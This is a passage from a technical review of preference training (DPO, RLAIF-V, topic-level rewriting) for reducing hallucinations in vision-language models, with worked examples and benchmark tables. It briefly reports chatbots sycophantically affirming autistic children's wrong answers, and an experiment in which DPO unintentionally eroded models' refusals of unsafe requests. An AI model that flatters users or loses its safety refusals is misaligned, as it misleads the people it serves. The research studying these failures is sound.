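| Material of the tower | Stone (0.91) | Brick (−0.62) |
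| Activity in the square | Busy (0.86) | Crowded (0.79) |
| Time on the clock | 11:20 (0.84) | 6:00 (−0.93) |
| Vehicle | Blue van (0.74) | Red van (−0.58) |

The greedy strategy of He and colleagues uses the highest-scoring alternative on each topic for the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one for the rejected response. Pasting these directly into the template could produce awkward sentences or mixed styles, so the reference model rewrites the template using the chosen alternatives as "tips". It is told to make minimal changes, keep the original style and format, and follow a tip even if it conflicts with the image. Without the last rule, the model might correct the errors that the rejected response is supposed to contain.

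The finished preferred response is:

> A stone clock tower stands in a busy square. Its clock shows 11:20, and a blue van is parked in front.

The rejected response is:

> A brick clock tower stands in a crowded square. Its clock shows 6:00, and a red van is parked in front.

Both responses have 21 words and the same sentence structure. The preferred response is correct on all three facts that differ, whereas the preferred response in the pair of A and C gave the wrong time.

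The pair also contains one difference that is only in wording, because "busy" and "crowded" are both true. The greedy strategy picks the highest- and lowest-scoring alternatives on every topic, even if the model was right each time and only the wording varied. If the labeler consistently scores "busy" slightly higher, the word will correlate with the preferred label across the dataset, and the method will have created a new spurious feature.

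The real pairs He and colleagues published are less tidy than this one. In a pair about a skier, the preferred response has a "snowy path" and a red and white "outfit", while the greedy rejected response has a "snowy trail" and a "suit". The rejected response also has a sentence about the skier's fast and controlled descent that the preferred one lacks. In the six example pairs from the 2024 version, every preferred response opens in nearly the same words as the original description, but four of the six rejected responses open differently. Six chosen examples don't establish a pattern, but if the difference were common in the full dataset, a model could learn to prefer certain openings.

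### From obvious errors to plausible ones

A model that tends to confuse the two hands of a clock will often read 11:20 as 3:55 but rarely as 6:00, so training it to avoid 6:00 may do little to correct its usual mistake. He and colleagues argue that the greedy strategy can devote too much of training to obvious errors like 6:00. DPO gives a pair less influence once the model clearly separates the two responses, which probably happens early for errors that are easy to detect.

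The curriculum in the 2025 version therefore makes the rejected responses harder as training goes on. The preferred response still uses the highest-scoring alternatives. For the rejected response, the choice moves up the labeler's ranking, from the statements it most firmly rejects to those it finds more plausible. With ten different readings of the clock, the stages would look like this:

| Stage | Alternatives used in the rejected response | Readings of the clock (invented scores) |
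|---|---|---|
| First 60% | Lowest-scoring | 6:00 (−0.93) |
| Next | Bottom 20% of the ranking | 6:00 (−0.93) or 8:10 (−0.80) |
| Last | Between 20% and 40% of the ranking | 3:55 (−0.48) or 4:55 (−0.35) |

The last stage reaches 3:55, the model's usual mistake. Suppose that by this point the ranking offers no wrong alternatives on the other topics, because the model rarely misdescribed the tower or the van. The rejected response then becomes:

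> A stone clock tower stands in a busy square. Its clock shows 3:55, and a blue van is parked in front.

This is the template itself, so the finished pair consists of the model's own description and a copy with the time corrected. In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues made the same kind of pair by having a person correct the model's description.

Examples published by He and colleagues show a similar change. In the skiing pair, the later rejected response differs from the preferred one in a single clause, where "several other people nearby" becomes "several other skiers and snowboarders". In a pair about a kitchen, the later rejected response is the preferred one with an added sentence about a refrigerator, a toaster and a bowl. The preferred response has no true sentence in its place, so the two responses differ in length as well as accuracy, and the pair teaches the model to leave the objects out.

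The curriculum also risks including true statements in the rejected responses, because statements with higher scores are more likely to be true. He and colleagues intend the harder rejected responses to contain incorrect statements, but the labeler decides which statements are incorrect. A reading of 11:21 might be right and still score below 11:20. A rejected response that contains it would train the model on a distinction that doesn't matter or that no one could make from the photograph.

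### Headline results

Both research teams report results on Object HalBench, the object benchmark also used for RLHF-V. The rates below are the percentage of image descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image.

| Method | Model trained | Labeler | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 54.5 | 10.5 |
| RLAIF-V | OmniLMM-12B | OmniLMM-12B | 19.4 | 4.5 |
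| Topic-level rewriting, greedy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.6 | 4.0 |
| Topic-level rewriting, curriculum | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.6 | 3.4 |
| Topic-level rewriting | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.6 | 5.8 |

The two teams measured the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately and got slightly different rates. RLAIF-V achieved a relative reduction of 80.7% with the larger labeler, and topic-level rewriting achieved about 93% with the curriculum. Most of the reduction from topic-level rewriting came from the greedy strategy. The curriculum lowered the rate by a further 0.6 percentage points, or six descriptions in a thousand.

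These methods reduce mentions of absent objects much more than they reduce other errors. RLAIF-V lowered the overall hallucination rate, as judged by people, from 67.1% to 44.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 52.7% to 35.6% for OmniLMM-12B, which labelled its own responses. Both are relative reductions of about a third. He et al. report a relative reduction of up to about 41% on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 judges answers to a wider range of questions.

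A trained model can hallucinate less than its labeler. The labeler LLaVA-NeXT-34B mentioned absent objects in 12.6% of its descriptions, compared with 10.5% for the much smaller model that RLAIF-V trained on its feedback. In the human check, the labeler hallucinated in 53.4% of responses and the trained model in 44.5%. This is possible because the labeler only has to answer short questions about existing claims. It may invent a chair in a long description but still answer correctly when asked whether there is a chair.

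A later comparison is less favourable to topic-level rewriting. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) compares both methods with its own on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its own did best.

| Measure | Untrained | RLAIF-V | Topic-level rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object (%) | 51.3 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| AMBER, responses with a hallucination (%) | 36.8 | 15.8 | 20.4 |
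| HallusionBench, accuracy (%) | 46.8 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| CV-Bench, accuracy (%) | 61.9 | 42.4 | 63.6 |

Here RLAIF-V has the lower hallucination rates on both description benchmarks, which reverses the order in He and colleagues' results. Nam and Jeong had an interest in showing that their own method was better than both, but no obvious reason to favour one of the two over the other. The rates for RLAIF-V are also fairly consistent, at 10.5% in its own paper, 8.5% in He and colleagues' comparison and 8.6% here. The rate for topic-level rewriting is about three times as high as its developers reported. Different prompts, generation settings or model versions could explain the gap. Both methods clearly reduce object hallucinations, but it is uncertain which reduces them more.

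The last two rows show that fewer false objects in descriptions don't guarantee better answers to questions. Accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model gives false or inconsistent answers about images, fell with both RLAIF-V and topic-level rewriting. With most of the other methods that Nam and Jeong compared, it stayed close to the untrained model's. On CV-Bench, a more general test of visual understanding, accuracy fell sharply with RLAIF-V but rose slightly with topic-level rewriting.

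*MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025), the report on an open model with 8 billion parameters, describes using RLAIF-V as part of reinforcement learning and extending it to video. The developers also used RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checks to filter examples of step-by-step reasoning. On Object HalBench, 9.3% of their model's descriptions mentioned absent objects, compared with 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of similar size. They credit RLAIF-V for the low rate, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate its effect.

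### When the labeler shares the model's errors

A labeler that confuses the hands of the clock would give 3:55 a high score and 11:20 a low one. The preferred response would then contain 3:55 and the rejected one 11:20. Because the method keeps the rest of the two responses about the same, nothing else in the pair would counteract the error. If the labeler makes this mistake every time, the model being trained will learn it.

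This is more likely when the labeler resembles the model it labels, and most likely when they are the same model. When He and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B as its own labeler, the rate on Object HalBench still fell from 53.6% to 5.8%, nearly as low as with the larger labeler. On MMHal-Bench, however, the rate only fell from 51.0% to 44.8%. The benchmark has 96 questions, so faulty answers fell from 49 to 43, which could easily be chance. Perhaps a small model can check whether a common object is present, but is less able to check its own statements about number, position or time.

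OmniLMM-12B did better as its own labeler. Its overall hallucination rate fell by about a third, close to the reduction that LLaVA-1.5-7B achieved with a stronger labeler. OmniLMM-12B was the more capable model from the start, which fits the idea that self-labeling works when a model can detect errors it sometimes makes. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) relies on the same idea. It also extracts short questions from a model's responses, but it ranks the responses by their consistency with the model's own answers to those questions, so it needs no stronger labeler. This check would miss an error that the model makes in both its descriptions and its short answers.

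A labeler is more likely to choose a false statement when it picks the best of many alternatives. Suppose a labeler has a 5% chance of scoring any given false reading above the true one. With one false reading, the preferred response gets the wrong time in 5% of cases. With nine, if the errors are independent, at least one false reading beats the true one in 37% of cases, since $1-0.95^9=0.37$. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the increase would usually be smaller, but the highest-scoring statement will still tend to be one that the labeler overrates.

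A labeler's bias towards "yes" can affect RLAIF-V without affecting topic-level rewriting. If the bias raises $p_{\text{yes}}-p_{\text{no}}$ by the same amount for every claim, the ranking of statements within a topic stays the same, so topic-level rewriting would choose the same alternatives. But it changes which claims RLAIF-V rejects, because that depends on whether each score is above or below zero. With a strong enough bias, the labeler would accept nearly every claim.

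The wording of the questions can cause further mistakes. Both methods keep negative words when they convert a statement into a question, so "The tower is not lit" might become "Is the tower not lit?" A labeler shown an unlit tower could reasonably answer either "yes" or "no".

Even a perfect labeler can only choose from the alternatives the model supplies. If the model reads the clock correctly in 20% of attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is correct. If it does so in 2% of attempts, the chance is only 18%. When all ten are wrong, the preferred response contains whichever wrong time scores highest. A person correcting the description could read the clock and write 11:20.

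The template also limits which facts the model can learn from the pair. If the template doesn't mention the clock, it has no segment about the time that could be replaced, even if several of the other nine descriptions got the time right. The method therefore has the same difficulty with omissions as human correction does.

### When segments end up in the wrong place

If the visual test fails to separate the tower clock from the one in the shop window, "The clock shows 11:35" ends up in the cluster for the tower clock. The labeler then gets the question "Is the time on the clock 11:35?" without being told which clock is meant. It may well answer "yes", since the statement is true of the shop's clock. If this statement gets the highest score, the preferred response will give the wrong time for the tower clock, even though neither the model nor the labeler misread anything.

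The opposite mistake is to split one topic into two clusters. If the true reading, 11:20, and the false one, 3:55, are in different clusters, 11:20 can no longer replace 3:55. The rewritten response then keeps 3:55 or uses another reading from its cluster.

The 2024 version by He and colleagues offers some evidence that clustering matters. Absent objects appeared in 5.9% of descriptions from a model trained with both tests, compared with about 13% from models trained with only one. The researchers call their clustering method simple and leave improvements to later work.

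Even when the clusters are correct, segments can depend on each other. He and colleagues assume that the topics in a response are only weakly correlated, so that one can change without affecting the rest. This is reasonable for the colour of a van and the time on a clock, but less so when a description gives the time and then remarks that the square is filling up before lunch. If the rejected response changes 11:20 to 6:00 and keeps the remark, it contradicts itself. A model could then learn to avoid contradictions, which it can detect from the text alone, and learn little about reading clocks.

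One of the published pairs has a flaw of this kind. The greedy rejected description of the kitchen places a microwave on top of a refrigerator, then introduces a refrigerator in the middle of the room as if for the first time. The preferred description has no such repetition, so the rejected one has clumsier writing as well as false objects.

Preferred responses can also become inconsistent, because the labeler scores each statement separately. "Only one clock face is visible" and "Both clock faces show 11:20" might each get the highest score in its own cluster, but they can't both be true. The reference model can resolve such conflicts in the rewriting step, but only by departing from the tips or changing other parts of the template, and either would reintroduce unintended differences.

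The rewriting may also produce text that the model wouldn't normally write. Nam and Jeong raise this objection to methods that edit responses, among which they include topic-level rewriting. The objection is weaker here than for corrections by people or GPT-4V, because the model being trained writes the alternatives and does the rewriting itself. But it writes the alternatives in answer to narrow questions, and it rewrites the template under instructions to follow the tips even when they contradict the image. Both tasks differ from answering a user's request for a description, so the finished responses, unlike those in RLAIF-V, aren't ordinary samples from the model.

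## Training on two responses that are almost identical

Segment-wise replacement produces two responses that share most of their words, whether a person or the model itself supplies the replacement. DPO compares the probabilities of whole responses. How DPO treats a shared word depends on whether the word comes before or after the edit.

### Which words carry the signal

Suppose a user asks what time it is in a photograph. The preferred response is "It is 11:20 in the morning" and the rejected one is "It is 3:55 in the morning". Write $s_t(y)$ for the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of token $t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

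$$s_t(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

These amounts add up over a response, so the DPO loss for the pair depends only on

$$\beta\Big(\sum_t s_t(y_w)-\sum_t s_t(y_l)\Big).$$

The table works this out for invented probabilities before and after some training.

| Words | In the preferred response | In the rejected response | Contribution to the difference |
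|---|---|---|---|
| "It is" | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0 |
| The time | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 1.10 |
| "in the morning" | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.32 |

"It is" follows the same prompt in both responses, so its probability changes by the same amount and the two terms cancel. Most of the difference comes from the time, as it should. But "in the morning" follows 11:20 in one response and 3:55 in the other. DPO makes the phrase more likely after 11:20 and less likely after 3:55, which accounts for over a fifth of the difference here. From this part, the model learns something about which phrases go with which times, but not how to read a clock.

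In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to extract structured records from text. A rejected record may have one wrong label and otherwise match the preferred one, down to the brackets and field names. The training signal that falls on these unimportant tokens can add up, and the researchers call this spread of the signal gradient dilution.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025), a project on reasoning models, removes the shared opening of two responses from the DPO loss. Those terms already cancel in the standard loss, so removing them changes nothing. The shared words after the edit need attention instead, because their terms generally do not cancel.

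### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The loss depends on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even as both become less likely. Suppose the preferred response's probability falls from 30% to 20% and the rejected one's from 30% to 2%. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is lower. But the total probability of all other responses has risen from 40% to 78%.

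Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as "11:20 a.m.", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They point out that in mathematics almost any displacement is catastrophic, because few responses are correct. The same would be true of reading a clock.

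In their simplest experiment, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They trained each model on one prompt at a time, with one preferred and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
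|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |

The displacement was harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but could be harmful when they had similar meanings. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" could make it say "Yes".

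To see how this happens, consider how a model chooses its next token. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has a list of its own, $W_z$, and the product $W_z\cdot h$ is the token's score. Training on the pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, so the score of any token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}).$$

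Suppose these lists had only one number, which measured disagreement: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $1-2=-1$, towards agreement. Moving one unit in that direction adds 1 to the score of "Yes", takes 1 from "No" and takes 2 from "Never". If their probabilities started at 20%, 60% and 20%, they would become 69%, 28% and 3%. "No" is now eight times as likely as "Never" instead of three times, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is now the most likely of the three. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and training changes $W$ as well as $h$, but the same effect can occur.

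The subtraction removes whatever the two responses have in common. Deconfounded pairs are designed for this, so that training does not reinforce a particular tone or length. But it also removes any reinforcement of the good content that both responses share, which in this example is disagreement.

Ren and Sutherland had proposed a different explanation, the squeezing effect, in which lowering a rejected token's probability moves most of the lost probability to tokens that are already likely. Razin and colleagues prove that this can't be the whole explanation. In Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, where $h$ stays fixed, the upward push on the preferred token always offsets the squeezing effect.

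### Measuring similarity

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and call the sum $H_w$. Do the same for the rejected response to get $H_l$. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

and a higher score should mean more displacement. It simplifies the full theory, in which each product of embeddings has its own coefficient, by setting all the coefficients to one.

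They sorted the pairs in two general preference datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores showed more displacement, without exception. Preferred responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups and more likely in the lowest-scoring ones.

Edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. Pal and colleagues had earlier attributed displacement to small edit distances, based on controlled experiments. The newer result may not apply to near-identical pairs, because most pairs in general datasets are separately written responses, and even the closest of them probably differ much more than a description and its correction.

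A pair of identical responses scores exactly zero, and a pair can score higher if the rejected response is longer. Identical responses also produce no training signal, so displacement can't keep increasing with similarity until the responses are identical. A tiny difference produces a weak signal, but that signal continues until the model distinguishes the two responses.

### Training that undid refusals

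Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can do practical harm. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more:

1. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt.
2. A second model judged whether each response was a refusal.
3. A refusal beat a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them.
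4. DPO trained each model on its own pairs.

DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. Training lowered the probability of the preferred refusals and shifted some of that probability to responses that complied. Results were similar when the preferred response was chosen at random from two of the same kind, so the reward model's rankings of such pairs did not cause the drop.

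Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about equally well, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals.

The two refusals in each of those pairs share the intended feature but may be worded quite differently, whereas a description and its correction have similar wording but differ in the intended feature. The experiment therefore shows that pairs that don't differ in the intended feature can be dangerous, but it doesn't show this for pairs that differ only in that feature.

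### What later experiments add

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely, as intended. When many pairs were trained on together, they interfered with one another, which the paper suggests as a cause of displacement. The single-step result doesn't contradict the one-prompt experiments, which ran for more than one step. The theory of Razin and colleagues also allows for interference between pairs.

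*ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in models that accept images, but its result doesn't meet the definition of Razin and colleagues, which compares the end of training with the start. The DPO reward of the preferred responses, $\beta\log g(y_w)$, rose early in training and then declined to about +2, so these responses were still more likely than under the reference model. The reward of the rejected responses fell to −25, which accounts for almost all of the gap between the two rewards.

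The experiment closest to segment-wise replacement concerns chatbots that practise conversation with autistic children. A therapist shouldn't affirm a child's wrong answer, but models often do. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite such replies with as few changes as possible, producing 912 training pairs. Plain DPO shifted the probabilities of shared words more than their own method did, and it also changed how likely the model was to end its reply. Both changes accompanied repetition and overlong replies. However, the two replies in a training pair were only 37% similar by edit distance. Replies averaged just 13 to 17 Chinese characters, so even a minimal edit could replace most of one.

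### Giving the edited words more weight

Yu and colleagues trained RLHF-V with a variant they call dense DPO, which addresses dilution. Let $y_u$ be the unchanged tokens of a response and $y_c$ the corrected ones. Dense DPO replaces the log-probability of the response, both for the model in training and for the reference model, with a weighted average:

$$\frac1N\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=\lvert y_u\rvert+\gamma\lvert y_c\rvert.$$

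They set $\gamma$ to 5. If each word of "It is 11:20 in the morning" is one token, then $N=5+5=10$, and the time has half of the total weight instead of a sixth. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer responses from getting higher scores.

Dividing by $N$ can also change the probability of words that the two responses share. If the correction takes two tokens and the original error one, $N$ is 15 for the preferred response and 10 for the rejected one. "It is" then has a weight of 1/15 in the preferred response and 1/10 in the rejected one, so the terms no longer cancel, and training makes "It is" slightly less likely. The effect on each word is small, but it can add up in a long description with many shared words.

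To test the weighting, Yu and colleagues trained the same model on the same corrections with plain DPO. The table gives the percentage of responses with each kind of hallucination. The first four rows come from the 146 prompts that people checked, and the last from MMHal-Bench, whose 96 prompts are among those 146.

| Error | Before the corrections | Plain DPO | Dense DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 34.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
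| Positions | 17.1 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Numbers | 17.1 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| Any type | 65.1 | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| Any type, MMHal-Bench | 58.3 | 54.2 | 52.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that dense DPO makes better use of the corrections. But it produced 81 faulty responses overall against plain DPO's 84, a difference that could easily be chance, and it did worse on numbers. Most of the improvement comes from the corrected pairs, with either loss. Plain DPO trained on near-identical pairs also reduced hallucinations, without any obvious breakdown.

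Lai and colleagues reweight the words only in the rejected response. When computing its log-probability, they give the words that differ from the preferred response a weight $\alpha_{\text{diff}}$ above 1 and the shared words a weight $\alpha_{\text{shared}}$ below 1. They trained three models this way, and a human expert judged the models' replies to 182 test dialogues. On average, 90.8% of replies were free of sycophancy, compared with 83.0% after plain DPO.

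They attribute the gain to more precise feedback, but their formula also makes the shared words that come before the edit more likely. Each of these words now has a weight of 1 in the preferred response and only $\alpha_{\text{shared}}$ in the rejected one, which leaves a positive difference of $1-\alpha_{\text{shared}}$. Part of the benefit may therefore come from preserving what the two responses have in common.

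### Keeping the preferred response likely

Weighting by itself doesn't rule out displacement, because both responses can still become less likely. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024 with their Smaug models, adds a penalty that applies when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In the notation used for DPO, where $g(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of $y$, its loss is

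$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log g(y_w)-\log g(y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,-\log g(y_w)\big)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

When $g(y_w)$ is at least 1, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in DPO. In the earlier example, where the preferred response fell from 30% to 20% and the rejected one from 30% to 2%, the difference in square brackets is 2.3 without the penalty and about 0.3 with $\lambda=5$. Restoring the preferred response can then lower the loss more than pushing the rejected one down further.

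*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability is close to zero, though this must depend on $\lambda$. Its second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the loss reaches its minimum when the rejected response has zero probability, even if the preferred response is still unlikely. The remaining probability can then go to responses outside the data.

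The penalty has a further weakness on near-identical pairs because it is computed over the whole response. If "It is" becomes 1.5 times as likely, 11:20 loses a third of its probability, and nothing else changes, then $g(y_w)=1.5\times\tfrac23=1$. The penalty is zero, although the one word that matters has become less likely. Fodeh and colleagues describe the same problem in plain DPO as preferred-token erosion. They add a term that raises the probability of individual preferred tokens, but only where the model's prediction is uncertain.

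A simpler safeguard is to add a term to the DPO loss that rewards a higher log-probability for the preferred response, as in supervised fine-tuning. In the refusal experiment, this kept refusals from falling but raised them less than filtering the pairs did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also found that such a term largely suppresses the decline. The term doesn't prevent every failure of DPO. In *ECHO* (2026), models' vocabulary collapsed during preference training even with the term included.

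These safeguards can reduce performance. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, trained a model to repair programs with small changes, using pairs of working repairs in which the smaller one was preferred. On new kinds of bugs, the model trained with DPO-Positive fixed 71.8% of programs, compared with 78.7% for DPO, though its changes were smaller. The two repairs in a pair could differ greatly, so this result is weak evidence about near-identical responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple tests. A new loss needs to be tested against plain DPO on the kind of pair it is meant for.

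### Training only on the edit

In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by leaving out the rejected response. They taught Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese or without commas. An editor (a program or another language model) finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as few tokens as possible, fewer than two on average. Qwen3-32B continues from there, and the editor corrects the next violation, up to ten times.

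The main loss covers only the replacements. If $s_k$ is the text up to the $k$-th violation and $y_k^\star$ the replacement, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y_k^\star\mid s_k)\big].$$

A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the text it wrote between the edits. In the clock example, training would raise the probability of "11:20" after "It is" and exclude "It is" from the loss.

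In the most informative comparison, supervised fine-tuning on all tokens of the corrected texts raised compliance from 13% to 40%, while training on only the edits in the same texts raised it to 87%. The second term doesn't explain the difference, since compliance was still 85% without it, but removing it lowered compliance with new kinds of instructions from 68% to 30%. When new edits were collected as the model improved, compliance rose to 97% on the trained instructions but was only 34% on new kinds. Accuracy on olympiad mathematics fell from 61% to 57% with fixed edits and to 59% with newly collected edits.

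These violations are easy to detect, and an editor can always supply a valid replacement, but neither is guaranteed for a description of an image. Yakovleva and colleagues also describe a DPO version, which compares the replacement with the model's original words after the same $s_k$, but they leave testing it to future work. This version would remove every shared word from the comparison, but there would still be a risk of displacement, which Razin and colleagues found even in responses of one token.

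The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the words of the example up (+) or down (−). The scales differ between losses, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Loss | "It is" | 11:20 | 3:55 | "in the morning" after 11:20 | "in the morning" after 3:55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Dense DPO, $\gamma=5$ | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Lai and colleagues | $+(1-\alpha_{\text{shared}})$ | +1 | $-\alpha_{\text{diff}}$ | +1 | $-\alpha_{\text{shared}}$ |
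| DPO-Positive, with the penalty active | $+\lambda$ | $+(1+\lambda)$ | −1 | $+(1+\lambda)$ | −1 |
| Edited words only | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last loss is the only one that never directly lowers the probability of any response, so it doesn't displace probability from a rejected response. But it also doesn't train the model specifically to avoid the mistake 3:55.

### Precision against stability

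Researchers give conflicting advice on how similar the two responses should be. *DCRM* (2025) proposes rating pairs by the desired differences between their responses relative to the total difference, which favours pairing a description with its corrected version. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs whose responses are sufficiently distinct.

When two responses differ only in the time, DPO can't reward length or tone by mistake, and most of its signal reaches the word the labeler judged. But the standard loss then does little to preserve the probability of the rest of the response, and training can lower the loss by making the rejected time, 3:55, very unlikely without making the corrected time, 11:20, any more likely. It is uncertain how often this happens with corrected descriptions. The strongest evidence for displacement comes from single tokens and pairs of refusals, while plain DPO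 worked on the RLHF-V corrections. Developers can check for displacement by tracking the probability of the corrected words during training, because the preferred response's lead over the rejected one can keep growing while that probability falls.

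## Whether deconfounded pairs give better feedback

Feedback can improve in one respect without improving in others. Suppose one description of a clock tower gives the right time (11:20) and another gives the wrong time (3:55). The label is correct if the description with 11:20 is preferred. The preferred response is good if it also describes the tower, the square and the van correctly. The model learns more from the pair if 3:55 is a mistake it would have made itself.

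Researchers deconfound pairs mainly so that a model learns more from each one. But their experiments often change the labels or the accuracy of the responses at the same time, so if the model hallucinates less after training, it's unclear which change helped.

### Correct labels

In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of labelling responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The labeler either checked each claim separately or gave each response one overall score. The table shows how often people judged the response the labeler preferred to be at least as good as the other in the pair, and how the trained models did on Object HalBench and on AMBER's yes-or-no questions about images.

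| Source of the labels | Human agreement (%) | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 54.5 | 73.5 |
| Overall scores | 66.7 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| Claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 | 80.5 |
| Claim by claim, smaller labeler | 90.0 | 33.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4V ratings (VL-Feedback) | 92.3 | 37.9 | 72.8 |

Training on the overall scores achieved almost nothing. Ties count as agreement, so random labels could score above 50%, and the 66.7% agreement may not be much better than chance. Checking claims separately made the labels far more accurate. This gain came from better labelling rather than deconfounding, because only the scoring method changed.

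A smaller change to the scoring, using the share of rejected claims instead of their number, lowered agreement from 96.7% to 83.3% and raised the percentage of the trained model's descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 13.3% to 27.1%.

Most of these agreement rates are multiples of 1/30, so people may have checked only about 30 pairs per method. The difference between 20 and 29 correct pairs out of 30 would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the difference between the last two rows of the table would be less than one pair.

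Those two rows also suggest that correct labels aren't enough. People agreed with GPT-4V's ratings about as often as with the smaller labeler's, but the model trained on GPT-4V's ratings hallucinated more. VL-Feedback compares responses from several models, which might explain the difference. But GPT-4V also rated helpfulness and ethics, so its labels didn't reflect quite the same preference.

### Better responses

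Replacing segments changes the responses themselves. In *A Topic-level Self-Correctional Approach to Mitigate Hallucinations in MLLMs*, the first version of their work on topic-level rewriting, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Training pairs | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 73.5 |
| Whole responses ranked, nothing replaced | 9.7 | 80.9 |
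| Best alternatives against the original response | 6.4 | 76.8 |
| Best against worst, without in-context rewriting | 8.0 | 82.2 |
| Best against worst, without answers to narrow questions | 12.6 | 77.9 |
| Full method | 5.9 | 82.1 |

Most of the improvement on absent objects came without any replacement. The full method lowered the rate by a further 3.8 percentage points, but replacement without the answers to narrow questions ("What time does the clock show?") did worse than no replacement on both measures. Replacement also did worse than no replacement on absent objects when the method used only one of its two tests to group statements into topics. Replacing segments therefore helps only if the replacements are good, even though all these versions build both responses from the same template.

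The variant that uses the original response as the rejected one is closest to human correction. It did nearly as well as the full method on absent objects but 5.3 points worse on AMBER. The full method fills the rejected response with the worst alternatives, which widens the quality gap between the two responses. Its advantage over ranking therefore comes from both closer matching and a larger gap, and the gap may explain much of the difference on AMBER.

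But a wider gap isn't always better. The curriculum in the 2025 version makes the rejected responses more plausible as training goes on, which narrows the gap. Compared with the greedy strategy, it raised scores on RefoMB, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, by 20.8 points for quantities and 35.7 points for spatial relations, but by only 5.3 points for the existence of objects and 8.3 for their attributes. These categories are small, and the result for spatial relations is consistent with a gain of five questions out of 14.

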